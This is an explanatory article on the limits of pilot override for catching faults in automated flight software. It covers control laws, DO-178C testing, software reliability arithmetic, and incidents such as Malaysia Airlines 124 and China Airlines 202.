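# Limits of human override for catching faults in automated flight software

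## What does flight software control, and how can a pilot override it?

Automated flight software runs on an aircraft's computers, where it calculates how the control surfaces should move and sends the commands that move them. On most modern airliners it runs for the whole flight, even when a pilot is flying by hand. The software can contain faults, and the traditional safeguard is the crew. Pilots watch what the aircraft does and override a wrong command by stopping it, disconnecting the system or overpowering it. The limits of this safeguard came to wide public attention after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

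### From the sidestick to the elevator

An aeroplane manoeuvres by moving hinged surfaces. Elevators on the tail raise or lower the nose, ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft, and the rudder swings the nose left or right. On older types, cables, pulleys and hydraulic valves connect the pilot's controls to these surfaces. In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's inputs into surface movements. Concorde had an analogue version, and the Airbus A320 brought digital fly-by-wire into wide airline use from 1988.

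When the pilot of an Airbus A330 pulls back on the sidestick, a small hand controller beside the seat, sensors measure how far it has moved and send the signal to the aircraft's five flight control computers. Other sensors supply airspeed, attitude, acceleration and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (too large an angle causes a stall). The computer in charge of pitch then applies a control law, a set of formulas that converts stick position and sensor readings into positions for the control surfaces. *Flight Control Laws*, an article on the aviation-safety site SKYbrary, explains that in normal flight the stick sets a load factor, a multiple of the ordinary pull of gravity, rather than an elevator angle. The same stick movement gives the same load factor at any speed. The computer works out the elevator movement needed to produce that load factor and signals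 an actuator, which moves the elevator. Sensors measure how the aircraft responds, and the computer corrects its command.

*Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, a 2006 account by Airbus engineers Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, describes separate autopilot computers that send orders to the flight control computers in place of the pilot's inputs. Switching off the autopilot therefore leaves the control laws running, along with any fault in them.

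Automatic trim is a slower function with a large effect. The elevators are attached to the horizontal stabiliser, a larger surface that can also tilt to hold the nose up or down without steady pressure on the stick. On an Airbus in normal flight, the computers adjust this tilt continuously but stop during harder manoeuvres, such as those above 1.3 g or beyond 33 degrees of bank. Software can also move the stabiliser on an aircraft with otherwise conventional controls, as it did in the 737 MAX accidents.

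Flight-envelope protection is the part of the control laws that keeps the aircraft within set limits of speed, attitude, load and angle of attack. SKYbrary gives the A330's attitude limits as 30 degrees nose-up, 15 degrees nose-down and 67 degrees of bank. Pulling the stick fully back raises the wing's angle of attack only as far as the set maximum.

These functions depend on good data and working computers, so designers provide simpler control laws as fallbacks. Airbus aircraft start in normal law. After certain failures they drop to alternate law, in which the stick still commands load factor in pitch but several protections are lost. In direct law the control surfaces follow the stick, all protections are lost and the pilot must trim by hand. The last fallback is a mechanical back-up, which gives the crew just enough control to hold the aircraft level while they restore the computers.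 Airbus (2023) reports that since 2020 it has made more alerts and protections available in alternate law.

A change of control law can be part of an emergency. In 2009, ice on the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 produced inconsistent readings. The autopilot disconnected, and the A330 switched to alternate law, without its normal stall protection. The pilots stalled the aircraft and did not recover. The Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* (2019) lists difficulty recognising the switch to alternate law among the likely reasons for the crew's confusion.

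### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines faults, errors and failures as steps in a causal chain. A fault is the cause of an error. In software, it is a defect in the program or in the requirements behind it. An error is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong as a result. A failure happens when the error affects the system's external behavior, so that the system no longer does what it should.

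A program might garble a sensor reading if two messages arrive at the same instant. This defect is in the aircraft from its first flight but has no effect until two messages coincide. It is a latent fault until it shows some sign to the crew, to maintainers or in tests. When two messages do coincide, the computer stores an angle of attack of 40 degrees instead of 4, and that wrong value is an error. If a new reading overwrites the error before any calculation uses it, nothing happens. If the control law uses it and pushes the nose down, the system has failed. Aviation engineers call the resulting effect on the aircraft and its occupants a failure condition.

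Avižienis and colleagues also recognize that a system can meet its specification exactly and still fail, because the specification did not describe the function properly. Checking the system against that specification will not expose the problem.

The standard defence against broken hardware is redundancy, in which several units do the same job and the system compares their outputs. Suppose three sensors report angles of attack of 4.0, 4.2 and 19.0 degrees. A computer that takes the middle value uses 4.2, and if the disagreement lasts long enough, it can exclude the third sensor. If there are only two sensors and they read 4 and 19 degrees, comparing them shows that one is wrong but not which one.

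Voting works as long as the units fail independently. Two sensors that freeze at the same false angle will outvote the healthy one. Three computers running the same faulty program on the same good data will produce the same wrong answer, and the vote will accept it. These are common-mode failures, in which one shared cause defeats several redundant units. Software is especially prone to them because every copy of a program contains the same defects. According to Traverse and colleagues, Airbus partly addresses this by giving each flight control computer a command channel and a monitoring channel with different software. If their results diverge significantly, the computer cuts off its own output and another takes over.

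### What a pilot can do about a wrong command

The simplest override is to disconnect the autopilot. *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, in the online US federal code (eCFR), requires each pilot to have a quick disengagement control on the control wheel or its equivalent. On a fly-by-wire aircraft in normal law, the pilot then flies manually, but automatic trim and envelope protection keep working. Disconnecting the autopilot therefore works well for a fault in the autopilot itself but doesn't help with one in the control law.

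A pilot can also overpower the autopilot by pushing or pulling the controls against it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) uses "override" only for this case, in which the crew opposes the automation without first switching it off. It recommends that the autopilot disengage under a significant force, and notes that 25 pounds at the column or wheel has been the threshold on some aircraft types outside the approach phase. It also recommends that when the pilot's force is too weak to disengage the autopilot, automatic trim should not work against the pilot, which could cause a violent movement when the autopilot does disengage.

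In April 1994, the copilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 inadvertently selected go-around mode during an approach to Nagoya, Japan. According to Olson's *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (2001), the autopilot then used pitch trim to climb while the pilots used the elevators to keep descending. Pressure on the column did not disconnect the autopilot on that version of the aircraft, and the crew did not work out where the opposing force came from. The A300 pitched up to near vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The disconnect button would have ended the conflict, but the crew had tried a form of override that this design did not accept. The Congressional Research Service reports that the training simulator had behaved differently from the aircraft.

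A pilot may also overpower the autopilot only in part, which may be worse. In the same year, everyone on board an Aeroflot A310 died after a child at the captain's seat applied force to the control column for about 30 seconds. The ailerons switched to manual control while the autopilot kept the other controls. A light came on with no sound, and the pilots, who had previously flown aircraft with audible warnings, apparently missed it. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a UK government article from 2019, treats the crew's difficulty understanding the automated actions as their largest problem.

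Cut-out switches disable one function, or a small group, and leave the rest working. Aviation Today (1999) reported that one button on the yoke of the Embraer EMB-145 regional jet disables the autopilot, the elevator trim system and the stick pusher, a device that pushes the column forward near a stall. On the Canadair regional jet, a toggle switch by the captain's knee disconnects the stick pusher. A cut-out stops a movement but does not reverse it, so a stabiliser that has already run nose-down stays there until somebody moves it back.

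The pilot's most drastic option is to revert to a simpler control law. The Boeing 777 has a switch that disconnects its primary flight computers, and the pilot's inputs then go to the actuators through much simpler electronics. The pilot keeps full control of the surfaces but loses the autopilot, envelope protection and yaw damping, and the elevator and rudder become more sensitive at some speeds. Airbus aircraft change control law automatically when the system detects particular failures. According to Aviation Today's comparison of the two makers, Airbus aircraft had no single switch that let a pilot select direct control.

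### Limits that yield and limits that hold

That difference reflects a long disagreement about whether the pilot or the software should have final authority. On the 777, a pilot who rolls or pulls towards a limit gets warnings and feels increasing resistance in the controls, but can exceed the limit by applying more force. According to SKYbrary, these protections do not reduce the pilot's authority. Airbus limits in normal law are hard, so the pilot cannot exceed them by applying more force to the stick.

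In Aviation Today, Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot with the Air Line Pilots Association, argued that pilots should be able to exceed the Airbus limit of 2.5 g. The structure has a 50% margin above this limit, so it should withstand about 3.8 g, and a pilot facing a mountain might reasonably use some of that margin. Rogers granted that overloading the airframe is bad, but said structural integrity "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Supporters of his view cited a China Airlines 747SP that went out of control over the Pacific in 1985 and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000 feet in two minutes. The crew pulled 5 g in the recovery. Large pieces of the tail came off, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco.

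John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, replied that hard limits keep an aircraft out of such a dive. An A340 in the same position would have given up altitude to keep its speed. Near the ground, hard limits let a pilot pull the stick all the way back at once. The software then finds the best angle of attack, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust, and the aircraft loses less height than it would under manual control. Rogers proposed a button that would allow an extra half g with each press. Lauber objected that the extra half g might turn an incipient stall into a real one, and that there was no data for training pilots to use the button.

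Lauber's case for the average pilot on an average bad day seems strong. Airbus (2023) reports an 89% reduction in loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of aircraft with envelope protection. But those generations differ from older ones in many other ways, and the article's list of protected aircraft includes the 777 and 787, which have soft limits. The figure is therefore poor evidence that hard limits are safer than soft ones.

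Software and sensor faults weaken the case for hard limits. Both men were mostly arguing about a system that works correctly and a pilot who might know better than its designers. If the protection is acting on a false angle of attack, a hard limit holds the aircraft to the wrong boundary as firmly as it would to the right one. A soft limit with the same bad data is a nuisance and may take heavy physical effort to oppose, but the pilot can still override it. A hard limit therefore contains pilot error better but leaves the aircraft more exposed to the system's own faults, unless something other than the pilot catches them.

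### Time needed and time available

Having a means of override is only half the matter. The pilot also has to use it soon enough, and the condition can be written as an inequality:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + aircraft response time < time until the situation is unrecoverable

Time on both sides starts when the first wrong command takes effect, which may be well before any alarm. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, and diagnosis means identifying what it is. The Nagoya crew detected the problem but did not diagnose it. The left side includes the aircraft's own response because a dive continues after the pilot pulls up. The right side depends on height, speed and how fast things are getting worse. The 747SP lost some 31,000 feet before its crew regained control, and it had that much height to lose only because it was cruising.

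Under the US rule on autopilots in the eCFR, a malfunction may not create a hazardous deviation, assuming the pilot begins corrective action "within a reasonable period of time". For tests, FAA guidance states that recognising a sudden, full-deflection failure should not normally take less than one second. The test pilot then waits another three seconds in climb, cruise or descent, or one second in manoeuvring flight or on approach, before starting to recover. Below about 80 feet on landing, there is no added delay.

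In manoeuvring flight, the guidance limits bank to 60 degrees with those delays applied. As a rough calculation, suppose an aircraft is turning at 30 degrees of bank when a failure rolls it further in. If the pilot takes one second to recognise the failure and another to react, any average roll rate above 15 degrees per second takes the aircraft past the limit before the pilot touches the controls. The true margin is smaller, because the aircraft keeps rolling while the controls take effect.

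Slow failures may be no easier to correct than fast ones, because they give the pilot more time but can take that much longer to notice. The FAA accepts that a gradual roll in cruise may go unnoticed for a significant time unless the aircraft has a bank-angle alert. Designers can shorten the time needed to respond with better alerts or with a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks commands or aircraft state in flight and intervenes without waiting for the crew. Where they do neither, the pilot has to find the cause and choose a response within the one or three seconds that the guidance allows for reaction, since it allows no separate time for diagnosis or decision.

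## Why do software faults survive review, testing and years of service?

By the time a faulty command reaches a pilot, the fault behind it has got past the engineers who wrote the requirements, the programmers, the reviewers, the testers and the certification authority. Some faults then stay hidden through years of airline service. One reason is that most checks compare the software with its requirements, so they are poor at catching errors in the requirements themselves. Another is that some faults need a combination of events so rare that no practical amount of testing is likely to produce it.

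### Coding faults and requirements faults

A coding fault is a place where the program departs from its requirements. If the requirements are to reject any angle-of-attack reading above 40 degrees and the programmer types 400, a test with a reading of 50 will expose the mistake. A requirements fault is an error or omission in the requirements themselves, which the code follows exactly. For example, the requirements may not cover a sensor that fails, recovers and fails again, because nobody thought of it. The programmer then writes no code for that case, and the reviewer, who compares the code with the requirements, finds nothing missing. The tester works from the same document and writes no test for it.

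Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, concluded that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He relied on incident reports and anecdotes because manufacturers do not publish their internal data. This evidence would not include coding faults that developers caught before delivery or that never caused an incident. Still, one would expect this pattern if the industry checks code well and requirements less well.

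Engineers who analyse the safety of the whole aircraft write system requirements, which software engineers turn into more detailed software requirements. Rushby considers this handover the weak point. For a fuel system, the safety analysis covers the aircraft's balance, the loads on its structure and the supply to the engines, while the software requirements specify exactly how to pump fuel between tanks. A program can meet the software requirements perfectly and still leave the aircraft out of balance if whoever wrote them overlooked a case.

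### What DO-178C checks

Developers of airliner software normally follow DO-178C, a 2012 update of DO-178B from the American standards body RTCA. They first identify the worst failure condition the software could cause, which determines its development assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing, and level E is for software with no effect on safety. Software at higher levels must meet more objectives. Rushby counts 66 in DO-178B for level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D. Someone independent of the development team must check some of these objectives.

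Much of the work consists of linking documents. Traceability rules require developers to be able to follow each system requirement down to software requirements, code and tests, and back up again. Tracing these links reveals requirements that no code implements and suspect code that no requirement calls for. Some requirements emerge only during software design and have no parent requirement, so safety analysts must consider their effect on the aircraft. Reviewers compare each layer with the one above, and testers write tests from the requirements rather than from the code.

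Developers then measure structural coverage, which is the share of the code's structure that those tests have exercised. Level A calls for a demanding version named modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. For every decision in the code, the tests must show that each condition in it can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a program raises the ground spoilers, panels on the wing that help to slow the aircraft after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the thrust levers are at idle. Three tests are enough:

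| Test | Wheels on ground | Levers at idle | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the wheels, and tests 1 and 3 differ only in the levers. The outcome changes in both cases, so coverage of this decision is now 100%.

Now suppose the requirement should have included a third condition, that the pilot has armed the spoilers, but its author forgot it. The code lacks the condition too, and the same three tests still score 100% because coverage measures only code that exists. Coverage is better at revealing surplus code than missing code, since, as Rushby explains, tests that come from the requirements will not reach a branch that no requirement accounts for. This is partly why he wants engineers to apply formal verification, or mathematical proof, to the requirements as well as to the program.

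Testing also misses faults that depend on rare timing, because coverage records whether a piece of code ran, not when it ran relative to other code. Two tasks that share a stored value can each reach full coverage, and the program can still fail if one task interrupts the other between reading the value and writing it back. In September 2026, a request for an aircraft's identification code was interrupted by a higher-priority request in a ground system of NATS, the UK air traffic control operator. The resulting outage led to 2,000 flight cancellations. According to NATS's preliminary report, quoted by the Cyprus Mail, the update would have completed normally if the second request had arrived one millisecond earlier or later.

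Software faults also survive review and testing outside aviation. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug in Amazon's DynamoDB database that had got through extensive design reviews, code reviews and testing.

### Malaysia Airlines flight 124

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through about 38,000 feet on autopilot when the crew noticed a low-airspeed advisory. The captain's display then showed the aircraft approaching its overspeed limit and its stall speed at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) traced the upset to the air data inertial reference unit, which measures the aircraft's motion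 and sends the data to the flight computers and the autopilot.

The unit contained six accelerometers, six gyros and four processors, so that it could lose one of each and keep working. Its software compared the sensors and excluded any that had failed. The fault was in how the software tracked these exclusions, and it appeared only when four events happened in a particular order.

1. In June 2001, accelerometer number 5 failed. Most accelerometers that fail give a zero output, but this one could still produce high, false values.
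2. The software excluded it, and the aircraft's maintenance memory recorded the failure.
3. Each time somebody shut down and restarted the aircraft's electrical power, the unit started up again without checking that memory. The part of the software that chose sensors for the flight control outputs no longer recognised number 5 as failed.
4. On 1 August 2005, accelerometer number 6 failed. The software correctly excluded number 6, and then let number 5 back into the calculation.

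About a second later the aircraft pitched up. Navigation outputs such as position and ground speed stayed correct because the faulty algorithm managed only the sensors used for flight control.

Certification testing had covered every feature of the unit's navigation software, but no test reproduced a high-value failure followed by a restart and then a second large failure. The testers would have needed a particular reason to pick this sequence from so many. Six accelerometers give 30 ordered pairs of failures. If each accelerometer can fail to zero or to a high value, and a restart may or may not come between the two failures, there are 240 cases, not counting the gyros, the processors or a third failure.

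Earlier service had not revealed the fault either. The ATSB found the error in every version of the software, but in version 3 other functions happened to suppress it. In December 1998 the manufacturer released version 4, which changed those functions to make workshop repairs easier and exposed the error again. Good experience with version 3 was therefore no evidence about version 4. The manufacturer also found four other units in which two accelerometers had failed. None had produced erroneous output, apparently because their failed accelerometers had not output such high values.

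The unit's redundancy also helped hide the problem from the airline. By the summer of 2005 the unit had lost an accelerometer, a processor and a gyro, but it still counted as serviceable because it had lost only one of each. The maintenance computer was logging an internal failure, but there was no status message requiring anyone to replace the unit. Boeing told the investigators that operators based the decision whether to remove a unit in this state on economics, not safety. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a NASA paper on the flight, calls this failure masking.

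ATSB describes both an error in the algorithm and a set of conditions that the testing requirements did not identify. Hecht, in *Safety of Fly-by-Wire Systems*, attributes the fault to the requirements. Developers must show by at least one test that the software meets each stated requirement, so he reasons that if no test covered those conditions, the requirements were incomplete. This reasoning seems a little too simple. The specification might have contained a general rule never to use a failed accelerometer, and the software could have passed a test of that rule as long as nobody restarted the unit halfway through. In practice, coding faults and requirements faults overlap, because a requirement that is correct but vague leaves the programmer to decide how to handle the difficult cases.

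Hecht's broader point holds up better. He argues that dangerous faults tend to come from interactions between several abnormal states, which occur less often than ordinary failures but are not "extremely improbable". In another of his examples, an aircraft's computed position shifted without warning when the number of inertial units supplying its flight management system changed, say from three to two. Programmers had introduced that fault during an earlier modification. Unusual data can have the same effect as an unusual sequence. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) reports that spikes in angle-of-attack data led the computers on Qantas flight 72, an A330, to pitch the aircraft down in 2008.

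During development, Boeing gave the 777's primary flight computer a function that takes a middle value, in case the inertial unit ever produced abnormal outputs. Analysis and testing then indicated that such outputs could not occur, but Boeing kept the function, and it reduced the pitch-up on flight 124. The same confidence in the design had left the crew without a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the still-armed autothrottle added thrust, and the aircraft pitched up and climbed again. The crew flew back to Perth by hand and landed safely.

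### How many failure-free hours would be enough?

If testers can't think of every combination, they might instead run the software long enough that any dangerous fault would probably have appeared. The benchmark in aviation is one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. In Rushby's derivation, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, it has 100 such conditions in total. For none of them to be likely in the life of the fleet, each must occur less than once in a billion hours (10 million × 100).

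Suppose that a program fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need a run so long that a program as bad as λ would have had at most a 5% chance of surviving it:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so λT ≥ 3.0

With λ at one per billion hours, T is about 3 billion hours without a failure. One computer would need some 340,000 years to run that long, and a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then correct the fault, they have a new program, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

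*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that there is no practical way around the testing time needed to measure very high reliability. Software does not wear out, and it is either right or wrong for a given input and internal state, but its inputs arrive in an unpredictable sequence, so the mathematics of random failure still applies. Testing many copies in parallel would still take too long. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Testers cannot simply run the tests faster, because a flight control program takes in ten or more sets of data a second and usually runs its computer close to capacity. They must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

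Engineers can also track how reliability improves as they remove bugs, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first correction to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend had continued, engineers would have reached the target after removing 23 bugs. But the later bugs cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. This estimate also assumes that the trend holds over a range where nobody could check it.

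Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a run of perfect working. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the result is very simple. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

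t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A thousand hours without a failure therefore justify only a 50% chance of another thousand without one, and reaching the same probability for a billion hours takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. An observer who ends up far more confident than this must have been confident before testing began, so the question is what that initial confidence was based on.

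Littlewood and Strigini examined the usual kinds of evidence for software reliability, including a developer's good record. If ten previous projects using the same method have all succeeded, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the probability that the eleventh succeeds is 11/12. It therefore has about an 8% chance of failing, even if it closely resembles the earlier projects. Debugging also brings diminishing returns, since faults that cause frequent failures are found first. In one command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in total test time raised the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Any correction may also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one. Combining these kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat,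 but in their judgement not enough.

These arguments concern what anyone can demonstrate, and they do not imply that flight software fails more often than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini accept that very reliable complex software exists, and that operating records from many copies can show this afterwards. The difficulty is establishing it before the software enters service. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, head of avionics and electrical systems at the UK Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

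Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. He accepts that quantification is unlikely to be practical in every case, so his view qualifies the 1993 papers more than it contradicts them.

Rushby's answer is more ambitious. He noticed that DO-178B checks correctness, while the safety targets are failure rates, and nobody had explained how more of the first delivers less of the second. His link between them, which draws on earlier work by Littlewood, Strigini and others, is the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Simplified, the relation is

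P(failure) ≤ P(program is imperfect) × P(failure if it is imperfect)

Review and analysis reduce the first factor and testing reduces the second, so two modest figures can multiply to give a very low failure rate. Rushby, however, inferred a rate of perhaps one failure in 10 million hours, or worse, from the service record. When he wrote, some years before the 737 MAX crashes, no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to a software error, but there had been one accident with serious injuries and several incidents, on software with far less than a billion hours of use. If testing accounts for a factor of a thousand, then a level A program has something like a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect. These figures are plausible guesses, not measurements, but they put the real failure rate about a hundred times above the benchmark.

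### Do independently written programs fail independently?

Engineers get extremely reliable hardware by combining several ordinary parts, and they have tried to do the same with software. Identical copies of a program don't help, because they share the same faults. When the first Ariane 5 rocket flew in 1996, a number too large for its storage space caused an inertial unit to shut down. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had just shut down for the same reason, and the rocket was lost. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) also describes a front-line military aircraft on which all the computers failed and restarted as it passed through Mach 1. Dozens of these aircraft were already in use. Momentum and mechanical control carried the aircraft through the failure, and the pilot noticed nothing. The failure was discovered only because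 a weapons test had required extra recording.

The alternative is N-version programming, in which separate teams write different programs from the same specification and a voter compares the outputs. Butler and Finelli show how large the apparent benefit is. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two or more will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. At one input per second, the voted system has roughly a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the same three programs could have an hourly failure probability anywhere from zero to about 1%. The benefit therefore depends on assuming that the versions fail independently, which is an assumption about human mistakes rather than physical wear.

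In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program to the same requirements, and each program had to pass a series of acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million inputs. On average, a program failed on 0.07% of them. At that rate, two programs that failed independently would fail together about once in two million inputs, so a typical pair might never do so during the experiment. Coincident failures were far more common than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level.

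Researchers then disputed the credibility of such experiments. One objection is that the programmers were students. Ashmore and colleagues point out that neither this experiment nor a later, larger study used software from a rigorous process like the one for aircraft systems, and professional teams with different training might make more varied mistakes. However, Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the result. The larger study, by van der Meulen and Revilla in 2006, covered more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Versions in different languages were more diverse, but the benefit of having several versions shrank as the individual programs became more reliable, so using several versions may help the most reliable software least.

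Butler and Finelli also pointed out that no experiment, however well designed, can establish that programs reliable enough for aircraft fail independently, though experiments can refute independence for ordinary software. Researchers must observe coincident failures to learn about them, so they have to use programs that fail fairly often. Suppose that two excellent programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably still show no coincident failure, and the experimenters might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

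Programs can fail together even when the students who wrote them neither copied each other nor learned from the same textbooks. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that each version fails on one input in 1,000. If every input is equally hard, two versions will fail together on one input in a million. Now suppose that no version fails on 99% of inputs, and that each fails on a tenth of the remaining 1%. Each version still fails on one input in 1,000, but the two now fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The hard inputs are likely to be unusual combinations that testers also miss.

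Littlewood and Strigini accept that using different versions of a program brings some improvement over a single version, though much less than if the versions failed independently. Separate teams are unlikely to make identical typing errors, but if the specification omits a case, every team that follows it will omit the case too. According to Ashmore and colleagues, dissimilar software usually counts under DO-178C as protection on top of the standard's other activities. Engineers generally cannot measure how dissimilar two versions are, so they cannot say how much reliability the second one adds.

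### China Airlines flight 202

In 2020, an Airbus safeguard that pairs command and monitoring channels in each flight control computer caused a common-mode failure on an A330. China Airlines flight 202 landed in rain at Taipei's Songshan Airport on 14 June with 87 people on board, according to ASN, an online accident database. Within seconds, all three primary flight control computers had stopped working.

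AeroInside's *China Airlines A333 at Taipei on Jun 14th 2020* (2021) reproduces the Taiwanese investigators' findings. The command and monitoring channels of each computer are not exactly synchronised, so they can read the rudder pedals at slightly different moments. This hardly matters while the pedals are still. But if a pilot is moving them fast enough to cover their full travel in a second, readings taken 50 milliseconds apart will differ by 5% of that travel (these figures are illustrative). At touchdown, the software also switches from the flight control law to the ground control law. On flight 202, this switch happened while the pilot was using the pedals and the channels were unusually far out of sync. The first computer's two rudder orders differed by more than the permitted amount, and the computer dropped out.

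Control passed to the second computer and then to the third, and both failed in the same way as the first. The backups would have dealt with a broken circuit in the first computer, but they were receiving the same pedal movements during the same landing, and their channels were also far out of step. Engineers who later examined the first computer found nothing wrong with the hardware.

The pilots could still move all the primary control surfaces, in direct law, but they had lost most of the systems that help stop the aircraft. The ground spoilers need at least one working primary computer, the automatic brakes need two, and the thrust reversers need an unlocking signal from the first or the third. The flight data recorder registered the triple failure about four seconds after touchdown. The captain asked twice whether the automatic brakes were on, learned that they were not, and pressed the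 brake pedals fully about ten seconds after touchdown. A few seconds later he asked the first officer to brake as well. The A330 stopped 30 feet from the end of the runway.

The investigators found no fault with the crew's actions during the landing. They also concluded that the aircraft could have overrun the runway with a longer flare before touchdown or a worse surface, even if the pilots had applied full manual braking as soon as they realised the automatic brakes had failed.

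Airbus searched its records and found no similar event on the A330 and A340 family. Aircraft with the same type of electrically controlled rudder had by then completed 8.7 million flight cycles, each a take-off and landing, and 44.3 million flight hours. By the same arithmetic as before, 8.7 million landings without a failure give 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 2.9 million landings. A fault that occurs once in 10 million landings would have had a 42% chance of not appearing. The flight hours add almost no evidence, because this fault could act only in the few seconds around touchdown.

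Safety engineers disputed that this was a freak event. On a specialist mailing list, Dewi Daniels identified it as a Byzantine failure, a long-studied problem in which parts of a system receive conflicting versions of the same information and so cannot agree. Driscoll (2021) argued in his reply, *A real-world Byzantine failure*, that the recommended fixes would make a repeat less likely by some unmeasurable amount but would not remove the underlying problem. Driscoll was a Honeywell engineer who had worked on the cockpit computer system of the rival Boeing 777, and his reply was an informal message, not a published analysis. But his objection is serious, because nobody can measure an improvement in a failure rate that was already too low to observe.

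Airbus developed new software for the computers. Five years after the landing, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, issued *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0208* (2025), which required airlines to install it within 12 months on listed aircraft of one variant, the A330-941. EASA said the cause was undue triggering of the monitoring between the two channels. It did not explain in the directive how the new version handles the difference in timing, so it is unclear whether Driscoll's objection still applies.

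## How does certification rely on the pilot to contain a fault?

Developers cannot check every program as thoroughly as the most critical ones, so engineers first assess how much harm each function could do if it went wrong. This assessment determines how often the function may fail and how thoroughly developers must check its software. The assessment often depends on a pilot-response assumption, which is the manufacturer's assumption about how soon and how correctly a pilot will act on the failure.

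### From a failure condition to a target

Engineers work this out in a functional hazard assessment. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance that accompanies the US rule on system safety, recommends starting the assessment early and updating it as the design develops. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped or worked wrongly, and they name the failure conditions that could result. An automatic trim system could stop working, or it could move the stabiliser without a command, which is a separate and usually far more serious failure condition. At this stage it doesn't matter whether the cause would be a broken wire or a software fault.

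The engineers then rely on experience and judgement, sometimes with simulator or flight tests, to classify how severe each condition would be for the aircraft, its occupants and its crew. The severity class determines the probability target and, under the industry's standards, normally the development assurance level too.

| Severity class | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on crew | Most frequent acceptable rate, per flight hour | Software level |
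|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | Slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Too overloaded to work reliably | 1 in 10 million | B |
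| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacity | 1 in a billion | A |

The targets are averages across a fleet, and the FAA treats them as orders of magnitude. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is, with rare exceptions. This rule covers common-mode failures, because the FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

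The one-in-a-billion target goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, so it concluded that Concorde's systems should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is less than one in a billion flight hours. Rushby's derivation from the life of a fleet uses the same guess of 100 conditions. The FAA warns that meeting the target is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

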